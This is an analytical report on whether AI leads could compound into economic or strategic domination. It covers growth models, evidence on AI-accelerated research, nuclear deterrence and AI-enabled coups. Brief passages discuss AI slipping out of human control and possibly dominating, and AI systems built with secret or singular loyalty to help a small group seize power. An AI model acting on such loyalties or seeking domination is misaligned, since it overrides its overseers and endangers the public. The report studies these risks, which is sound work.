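People who understand both the software and the fighting may take the longest to develop. Horowitz pointed out in 2018 that armies would have to promote such people to use AI well. Dotterrer, who belonged to the first group of officers in the US Army's AI Scholars programme, reports that its members have had worse promotion results than the army as a whole. The programme takes four years, which leaves them little chance to complete the assignments that promotion boards expect. In December 2025 the army created a separate career track for AI officers.

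## When does a lead grow instead of fading?

A rival that needs nine months to copy and adopt an idea will catch up if the leader makes no further progress. But the rival may fall further behind if the leader uses those months to build on its gains, as the station baker did by putting the profit from one shop into the next. Whether an AI lead would compound like this depends on how much each gain helps produce the next, compared with how fast rivals catch up.

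*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models that comparison mathematically. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sytsma takes to mean AI that can do any task a person can. In his terms, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its lead until the follower can no longer restore balance. A country with this advantage is able to dominate, whether or not it wants to, and could still lack Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

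### Four gaps between two economies

Sytsma's model tracks four gaps between a leading economy and a follower. The technology gap is the difference in how capable their AI is, and the deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and power that run the AI, and the capital gap covers other productive assets such as factories. He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A log gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

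If x is the technology gap, z the deployment gap and k the capital gap, the gap in income per person is

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z),

where α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3.

The technology gap shrinks as the follower copies the leader, but it widens if using AI more gives the leader data and experience for improving it. The deployment gap shrinks as the follower's firms adopt AI, but it widens because better AI is worth using in more places. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, these effects reduce to two equations:

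yearly change in x = βz − ax

yearly change in z = ρx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which the two gaps decay, β is the effect of deployment on technology, and ρ is the effect of technology on deployment. If β is 0.25, for example, a leader that is 10 percent ahead in deployment gains about 2.4 percent a year on its rival in technology.

To see when the lead grows, suppose the deployment gap stays at z for a while. The technology gap then settles where its gains equal its losses, at βz/a. A technology gap of that size adds ρβz/a to the deployment gap each year, while decay removes bz. The lead therefore grows if

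βρ > ab.

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It doesn't require AI that improves itself, and it can widen a lead even though each gap would fade without the other. If better AI also helps the leader build even better AI, the technology gap can grow without help from deployment, so that a becomes negative. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

### Just above the threshold

The following example is original to this report. Suppose both gaps decay at 0.14 a year, which alone would halve them in about five years, and the two cross-effects, β and ρ, are equal. If the technology and deployment gaps also start equal, each grows at a yearly rate of β − 0.14. The last column of the table assumes that the leader begins with twice the follower's income, that hardware is plentiful and that capital adjusts quickly.

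| Both cross-effects | What happens to the log gap | Leader's income after 20 years, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halves in about 5 years | 1.04 |
| 0.13 | Halves in about 69 years | 1.8 |
| 0.15 | Doubles in about 69 years | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | Doubles in about 6 years | About 520 |

The threshold lies between the second and third rows, where βρ equals 0.14², or about 0.02. A lead fades on one side of it and grows on the other, but the two would look much alike for a generation. After five years, the leader would have 1.9 times the follower's income if the lead were fading and 2.1 times if it were growing. The outcome changes substantially only well past the threshold, because each doubling of the log gap squares the income ratio. A leader with twice the follower's income would have four times as much after one doubling, sixteen times after the next and 256 times after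 the third.

Sytsma advises governments to monitor which regime they are in rather than the size of the lead. Near the threshold, economic statistics would probably be too imprecise to show which one it is, though a mistake there would do little harm for many years. A government would learn more from an estimate of how fast the gap is growing than from a yes-or-no answer about whether it will grow.

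### When hardware runs short

An economy can't run more AI than its chips and power supply allow. In Sytsma's model, once the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, only the hardware gap counts towards learning. This slows the flywheel but gives the leader another way to extend its lead. The leader can spend part of its extra income on hardware, run more AI on it, learn from that and earn more.

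Let d be the decay rate of the hardware gap and μ the strength of reinvestment, meaning how much a gap in income widens the gap in hardware each year. If capital adjusts quickly, this loop widens the lead when

βμ > a(d − μ).

With both decay rates at 0.14 and β at 0.25, μ has to be above about 0.05, which on Sytsma's scale means spending roughly 5 percent of national income a year on AI infrastructure. He puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at about $410 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of world output. A leading country would spend a larger share than that, but in this example it would still need a very large programme.

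Slow investment in ordinary capital can delay a lead's growth but seldom prevents it. When hardware is plentiful, the gap in capital follows the gaps in technology and deployment but does not affect them. If a leader's factories take years to catch up with its AI, the leader gets rich later and the follower has more time to respond.

### What happened in 4,000 simulated contests?

Nobody knows the true values of β, ρ or μ, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with most values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. On average across these settings, the lead faded in 21 percent of runs. In 51 percent, it grew into a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. If the two economies started out equal, reaching that gap would require the leader's to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

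In the remaining 28 percent of runs, the lead was growing but did not reach a hundredfold. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, although the leader's income in year 20 was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

A longer head start made large gaps more common. The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 42 percent with a three-month head start to 60 percent with a two-year one. The share of leads that faded stayed close to 20 percent throughout, because in this model a lead's initial size does not affect whether it grows.

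Self-reinforcing technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 percent. Hardware reinvestment produced 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone produced two. In a newsletter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with the technology took as little as three years.

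Much of this follows from the ranges he chose. He drew the technology gap's own yearly growth rate evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, so the technology lead reinforced itself from the outset in about 62 percent of runs. In his equations, every such lead eventually grows. By this report's calculation, about 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the runs in which technology tended to spread. For someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development, the relevant figure is therefore 5 to 6 percent, not the 51 percent across all runs.

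The upper limit of +0.50 is also hard to justify. Sytsma derived it from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. After allowing for copying and for software that matters little to the economy, he arrived at about 0.53. But this figure is the amount by which the log gap would widen each year, and his model multiplies it by the existing log gap. The two calculations give the same result only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that, leads in the model grow faster than the estimates imply.

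The flywheel did poorly even though its threshold was easy to pass. Sytsma drew β and ρ from 0 to 1, and by this reference's calculation about 86 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology satisfied βρ > ab. But hardware usually ran short as deployment grew, which stopped the flywheel. For a country hoping to gain from wide use of AI, chips and electricity may therefore matter more than how well its firms learn.

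### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. He tested two packages of measures. "Full-stack denial" cuts the leader's access to advanced chips and obstructs its efforts to build more infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of third countries through standards, procurement rules and restrictions on platforms.

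| Share of hundredfold gaps avoided | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The right-hand column describes only about 80 runs, but the contrast is too large to be chance. It depends, however, on how Sytsma defined a strong policy. Strong denial lowers the technology gap's own growth rate by 0.06, while the positive rates in the range he drew from average about 0.25. A reduction that small could seldom turn a growing lead into a fading one. His result shows that a modest slowdown comes too late once technology reinforces itself, but not whether a drastic one would too.

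Acting earlier helped when technology was self-reinforcing. Strong denial avoided about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower applied it early, twice the share it avoided if the follower waited until the gap was fivefold. Sytsma concludes that a weaker policy adopted early does better than a stronger one adopted late. That seems less true where hardware reinvestment drives the lead. In those runs, applying strong denial earlier made little difference, but strong denial applied at a fivefold gap succeeded three times as often as weak denial applied at the same point.

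In these simulations, the follower pays nothing for its policy and the leader never retaliates. A real follower with a fifth of its rival's income might struggle to cut that rival off from anything. The denial results are best read as a guide to which links in the loop are worth attacking if the follower has a way to attack them.

### How far can the model's assumptions bend?

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, so an economy with more AI always gets proportionally more work from it. He argues in an appendix that a decisive advantage would still be possible if AI and people were imperfect substitutes, and that the effect on income would recover as AI came to do most of the work. This holds if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, but Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.25 for the stages of software production.

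At an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the appendix's formula gives a very different result. When AI and human work are equal, 1 percent more AI adds 0.5 percent to effective labour. When there is twice as much AI work as human work, it adds only 0.11 percent, and the figure keeps falling towards zero as AI work grows. A deployment gap then produces hardly any income gap, however wide it becomes. Sytsma could fairly reply that software tools that need a programmer aren't AGI. His model assumes that this kind of bottleneck has already gone, so it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

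The rates in the model also stay the same however large the gap becomes. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income would have an enormous amount to copy, so it might catch up faster. Sytsma acknowledges that if it did, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap. But he also thinks learning from deployment might get stronger as AI improves, which would widen leads faster.

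In the model, AI systems also do what their operators intend, with no misuse and no loss of control. If failures were common, they would probably hurt the leader most, since it uses AI most widely, and its lead would grow more slowly or shrink.

The ranges for β and ρ are not based on data, as Sytsma acknowledges. He used the simulations to find patterns that hold across many assumptions, so the 51 percent is not a probability that one country will dominate. The pair of inequalities is the more durable result. They identify the quantities someone would need to measure, and they prove that copying alone doesn't guarantee that a lead will fade.

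### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The outcome of those simulations depended most on whether a technology lead reinforces itself. The best current evidence on this comes from AI companies, because public tests can measure what a model can do but not how much faster its makers work with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives this reason for publishing evidence about the company's own staff.

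In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" on this scale, devised by Epoch AI, means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates with people in more than 90 percent of the work, and operates fully autonomously in none of it. In August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

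That is a fast change in who does the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. By Amdahl's law, if the 26 percent had once taken 26 percent of the time and now took none, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the constraint there is now people checking code.

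Anthropic also made the measurement itself, from internal records such as Slack messages. METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size and wording, among other things, and pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Outside checks may improve, because Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

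### How strong would the feedback have to be?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what would make AI progress self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and the computing power used to train models. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

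The calculation follows one pass through a loop in which better AI adds to research effort, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI better. An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same capability with less training compute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, and progress sustains itself if the product is above 1.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more effort is assumed to eventually bring 1 percent more efficiency. In past models, 1 percent more efficiency was worth about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nobody has measured well how much extra research effort one more point brings. For the loop to sustain itself, one more point has to bring about 15 percent more effort. That effort would bring 15 percent more efficiency, which would bring about one more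 point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They add that a gain in people's productivity overstates the gain in research, because research also depends on computing power.

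At 9 percent, each point of progress would lead to a little over half a point more, then about a third of a point, with each further gain smaller than the last. By this reference's arithmetic, the total would level off at about 2.3 times the original improvement. AI can therefore make research considerably faster without making progress self-sustaining.

The margin is less certain than it looks, because 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 percent, above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower than assumed. The paper cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent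 would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI, for example, said in July that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might soon fall below it again. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so without spare chips, thousands of AI agents would have to wait to run their experiments. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, for example, can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress may come in spurts that end when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck.

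Faster progress in AI research may also fail to reach the rest of the economy. An AI system could become excellent at optimising code but remain mediocre at work whose results are harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would strengthen a developer's lead over other developers without raising a country's income much.

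### Does faster progress widen the lead?

The whole field can accelerate without anyone pulling ahead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models several research organisations whose shared improvements make the field self-amplifying, even though no single organisation would be on its own. In Sytsma's terms, the technology gap reinforces itself only if progress compounds faster than rivals can copy it.

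So far developers have stayed close together. In Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, 22 points separated the first and fourth companies' models in March 2026, on a rating scale like the one used in chess. With a gap that size, people comparing answers from the two models would prefer the leader's about 53 percent of the time. However, the best closed model's lead over the best open one had widened from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent.

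Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback was still below its threshold during the period these scores cover. A constant delay would matter more if progress sped up. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, the gap would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

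Tom Davidson considers what such a lead could do to the world economy in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He presents it as speculative. Countries' growth has been roughly exponential in recent history, so two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. (He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.)

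His charts use an equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose one country has twice the output of another and initially grows at 4 percent a year, while the smaller one grows at 2 percent. The larger economy would be six times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 26 times after 24. Its output would become infinite in year 25, so physical limits would have to slow its growth before then. Unlike Sytsma's leader, the larger country can extend its lead through size alone, without better technology or faster learning.

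The calculation treats countries as isolated from each other. If they trade, the size of the trading bloc matters, and the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. The countries producing the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A quarter can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the American share to about 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

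No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips, for example, depend on work done in many countries. Davidson imagines that suddenly ending trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but he doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. If the leader's economy doubled every year, it would recover in under two years, and it could avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

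He finds the spread of technology a much harder objection to answer. The leader has to discover things, while others can copy its discoveries, buy its products and take them apart, or train models on its AI's outputs. The leader's own companies would also help them. An American AI company would earn most by selling its services abroad, because much of the world's machinery and most of its workers are outside the United States. A German manufacturer might rent American AI to redesign its factory and build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run and might hand the customers to China.

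A reader who replied to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the discussion site LessWrong thought this objection weaker than it looks, because leaks and spying happen at human speed. If a country progressed at a hundred times the normal pace, its secrets would not leak a hundred times as fast. This is a good reply where rivals depend on spies and departing engineers, but it works less well for the German factory, where the leader's own AI delivers the knowledge as fast as the customer can use it. Whether a lead grows therefore depends largely on whether the leader sells its best AI or keeps it.

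Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology spreading. He doubts the United States would make that effort against other democracies, since it would conflict with many American values. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or that a small group that had seized power would try to outgrow other countries.

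Members of such a bloc might worry that it will later split too. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't face the problem because its government could prevent a split.

A leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, for example. Suppose that when it became possible to collect the rest, a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of it. Other countries could later learn everything that country knew and still have only a tenth of the energy. It is less clear whether a country with 60 percent of output could take far more than 60 percent of the energy, since the others would have strong reason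 to resist.

Davidson extends the argument to a single company, which he considers unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then, before the monopoly ended, would have to build more physical capital than the rest of the world has. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. To exceed that in nine months, a company that began with $1 trillion would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, which is closer to what he expects soon after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that AI might be well beyond AGI by then, which would make faster doubling more plausible. The company would also have to persuade its government not to intervene while it built industrial capacity with potential military uses.

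## Could an action advantage let one actor dominate the rest?

A company that owned more machinery than the rest of the world could still lose it to a government with soldiers. Wealth brings domination only if its owner can also defeat, disarm or control anyone who resists. An actor who can do this has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. His 2014 definition, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), includes technological advantages and any other kind. A state could have such an advantage and never use it, because the definition requires only the ability to dominate.

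### From more projects to domination

To dominate its rivals, a state with a much higher action rate than theirs would first have to pursue many research projects at once. One project would have to produce a breakthrough, or many small gains would have to add up to a long lead. The state would then have to use its lead before rivals could respond, and afterwards stop them from recovering.

Some writers on AI expect all of this to happen quickly. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI that does AI research gives the leader a growing technical lead, which the leader uses to develop new weapons and then to shut down every other AI programme by threat or force. Amadori and colleagues describe this doctrine without endorsing it, alongside two others. One holds that humanity will lose control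 of AI, and the other that AI will replace much human work without overturning the balance of power.

A higher action rate helps an actor discover a powerful weapon first. Suppose the leader runs 10,000 research projects and its rival runs 1,000, and each project has about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of discovering the same weapon. The leader makes the discovery first about 91 percent of the time, and the rival then needs another year on average. But the leader still has to build and use the weapon. If the rival can prepare a defence as soon as it makes the same discovery, the leader's chances depend heavily on how long the weapon takes to build.

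| Time the leader needs to build and use the weapon | Chance that it discovers the weapon first and uses it in time |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% |
| 1 year | 33% |
| 3 years | 5% |

Having ten times as many projects nearly guarantees the discovery but helps a leader little if it builds slowly. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), makes a similar point about the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb exploded only in July 1945. Wu adds that developing a way to resist domination usually takes less time than developing a way to achieve it.

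The calculation also treats the projects as independent, which projects run by copies of one AI model would not be.

### Can a short lead be enough?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could gain the ability to dominate even if AI improves gradually. People who expect gradual improvement often conclude that nobody will dominate, because other projects will always be only slightly behind. Kokotajlo assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast and with no sudden jump in capability. Under that assumption, he put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate at 30 percent or more.

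Kokotajlo began with military history, using a scale like the one in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would rate about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He inferred that a thirty-year lead would have let a great power of the industrial era conquer everyone else. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

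A project can get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. It can use everything its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it only needs more secret discoveries than any other single project has. Like the reader who replied to Davidson, Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. He noted that the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb, even with spies inside the American bomb project. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI company.

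Kokotajlo admitted he was no historian, and some of his numbers are too high. He wrote that a six-month lead might be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. Six months at 10 to 100 times that pace would be worth 5 to 50 years, and would reach the thirty-year mark only if progress were at least sixty times as fast.

A more serious problem is that Kokotajlo confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time, as he later recognised. Suppose the world finds 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 100 that its rival lacks, which puts it one year ahead. If research becomes ten times as fast and the leader's lead is still 100 ideas, the rival needs only about five weeks to find that many. The leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

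A leading actor could keep its lead if it made nearly all its discoveries itself. But if nine in ten of its new ideas come from public research, its rival gets those ideas too, and its lead in time shrinks as the whole field accelerates. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but still thought a company doing perhaps 30 percent of the important research at the start might come to dominate.

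His correction also weakens a claim that Amadori and colleagues attribute to the dominance doctrine, that once AI automates research, even a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. If two projects follow the same accelerating path, the gap in their capabilities grows, but a follower that starts six months behind still reaches each level six months after the leader. The leader gains a great deal if a fight depends on the capability gap and it can act within those six months. If it needs a year to build what it has designed, the follower will have the same design before the leader finishes building.

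### Rivals who are only slightly behind

A better-known version of the argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It concerns superintelligence, or AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", superiority in conflicts that stay below the nuclear threshold, from a "strategic monopoly", which would let one state reshape world affairs on its own terms. A state might reach such a monopoly by running a great many AI systems as researchers, each helping to build better ones. They think the first state to do this could gain a lasting lead, and they compare its position with that of the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

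That comparison assumes a very large gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might overwhelm an opponent who has only today's systems, but they question whether it would overwhelm one whose AI is nearly as good. Suppose AI improves through thirty levels. An actor with level 30 AI might easily defeat one with level 15 but still not defeat one with level 29. There may be no single level at which domination becomes possible, in which case reaching a particular level first would not guarantee it.

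The leader would therefore need a wide gap, and rivals have several ways to keep it narrow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research suggesting that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal that model. On one widely used five-level security scale, only the highest level would protect a company against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025, most people placed AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes would not have taken them to level 4.

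A rival that stole the leader's newest model every six months, and could use it at once, would never be more than six months behind. In practice, a thief would be further behind, because it would also need chips to run the model and people able to improve it. AI may also help companies secure their networks, but it helps attackers too, and nobody knows which side will gain more.

AI that rapidly builds better AI could still produce a wide gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid change would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI. A government that no longer controls its systems has no decisive advantage, however powerful they are. This is a good argument against expecting any human actor to dominate, but it offers little reassurance to anyone else, because the AI might dominate instead.

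They also ask whether a country should race to develop AGI first, and compare its choices in a table of payoffs. These are the payoffs they assign to one country after weighing the arguments above. Where someone who favours racing would assign a different payoff, it appears in brackets. The numbers give only the country's order of preference among the outcomes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
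|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 (4) | 1 (2) |

With the bracketed numbers, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for both countries racing, because that risks catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because it might not lead to domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

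Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers support this less strongly than they suggest. Under those numbers, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races, so a government unsure of its rival would have reason to race. The case for restraint therefore requires either that racing alone be slightly worse than mutual restraint, or that holding back make a rival more likely to do the same. They do argue that racing can persuade a rival to race, and that treaties with inspections and penalties could change the payoffs.

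### Nuclear retaliation

A country with a small economy and backward AI may still be able to destroy an attacker's cities with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI is unlikely to change this. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.

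Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as a government fighting for its survival usually does.

An attacker could avoid nuclear retaliation only by destroying the other side's weapons first or by stopping nearly all of them in flight. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an AI-assisted attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one weapon survives. At 99.9 percent each, that chance is still about 10 percent. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft all at once, and could never test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon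 doubts that AI could reliably estimate the probability of success.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, disagrees. He expects a military advantage that is "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", with better sensors to find missiles and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile. Fearon answers that the weaker side would adapt by adding decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or by delivering nuclear weapons without missiles. The weaker side could take many of these measures without AGI.

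Fearon has the stronger argument in the near term, because a defence has to work almost perfectly the first time anyone uses it. His argument is weaker if AI can rebuild a whole industrial base in a few years while a rival's weapons change little. He expects rebuilding to be slow, since even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree.

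Nuclear weapons also offer only limited protection. Most countries have none, and Fearon accepts that better AI could help an army take territory from those countries, or land that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. The leading actor could also outgrow its nuclear rivals without attacking them. North Korea is safe from invasion but has little influence over the world economy. An actor that outgrew its rivals would lack the complete domination Bostrom describes but would still get its way on most questions.

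### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not gain control of the world. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Wu concludes that the difference in capability between the two countries was too small to make the United States dominant.

Another reading is that American leaders could have done more with the bomb but chose not to. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes against the Soviet Union. Bostrom, as Wu summarises him, thought that uncertainty, difficulty coordinating and a limited desire for power can keep a human organisation from using a decisive advantage. He expected these to restrain an AI system less.

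The bomb was also a single kind of weapon, whereas AI might improve surveillance, factories, cyberattacks and research at the same time. The four years of American nuclear monopoly are good evidence that even a long lead in the most destructive weapon doesn't automatically bring domination, but they are much weaker evidence of what a ruthless government could do with a lead in nearly everything.

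### Would rivals wait to be dominated?

A state that expects to lose its independence has strong reason to act while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise against a bid for monopoly, which would invite sabotage. They propose a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power would expect its rivals to use covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres to disable any project that came close to superintelligence. Hendrycks also told Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, that no country can assume it will have a substantial lead.

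The threat of sabotage or attack by rivals could slow a leader down, but it may not stop one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms don't depend on any one building, and that as these improvements accumulate, developers may eventually do without the largest data centres. If companies also learn to resist sabotage and cyberattacks, missiles will be the only option rivals have left. One government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its opponent was training a superintelligence there.

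The belief that AI will let one actor dominate the rest can cause a war even if the belief is false. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, distinguishes what a technology can do from what leaders think it can do. A government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent might strike first, even if Fearon is right that its deterrent is safe.

Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid this with a deal. Once American victory was certain, the United States would offer China and others a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs, and in return they would give up developing such systems themselves. The difficulty is making that promise credible, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. A leader that could break its promise without penalty would struggle to convince anyone, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible when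 no such promise is credible.

Weaker states could instead pool their research. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that such a coalition would be harder to run than a trade embargo, since AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. That argument is less convincing now that agents do much of the work. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. In that case somebody could still dominate, but it might not be the original leader. A coalition of thirty governments would also have to agree on how to use its power, so it would probably be more restrained than a single government.

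### A small group inside one country

A group that seizes power in its own country does not have to be ahead of any other country, and other countries' nuclear weapons do not protect citizens from their own government. The main obstacle has usually been that such a group needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse, stall or warn somebody. A president who orders troops to close parliament, for example, depends on officers to pass on the order, soldiers to obey it and officials to keep the country running afterwards.

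Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could replace these people and describe three ways this could help a group take power. A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning they obey one person rather than the law. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

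The need for helpers can protect against a plot because any of them might expose it. Suppose a plot requires a thousand people, each with a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number of people to ten, that chance rises to 95 percent. Real plotters don't always need complete secrecy, and people often wait to see what others do, but a plan that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail.

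This danger would exist even if every great power had equally good AI, because it depends on the group's advantage over everyone else in the same country. A state that kept pace with its rivals by putting AI throughout its army and civil service might make itself easier to seize. The group would still need machines to do the physical work of soldiers and police, so a chatbot that writes excellent plans would not be enough.

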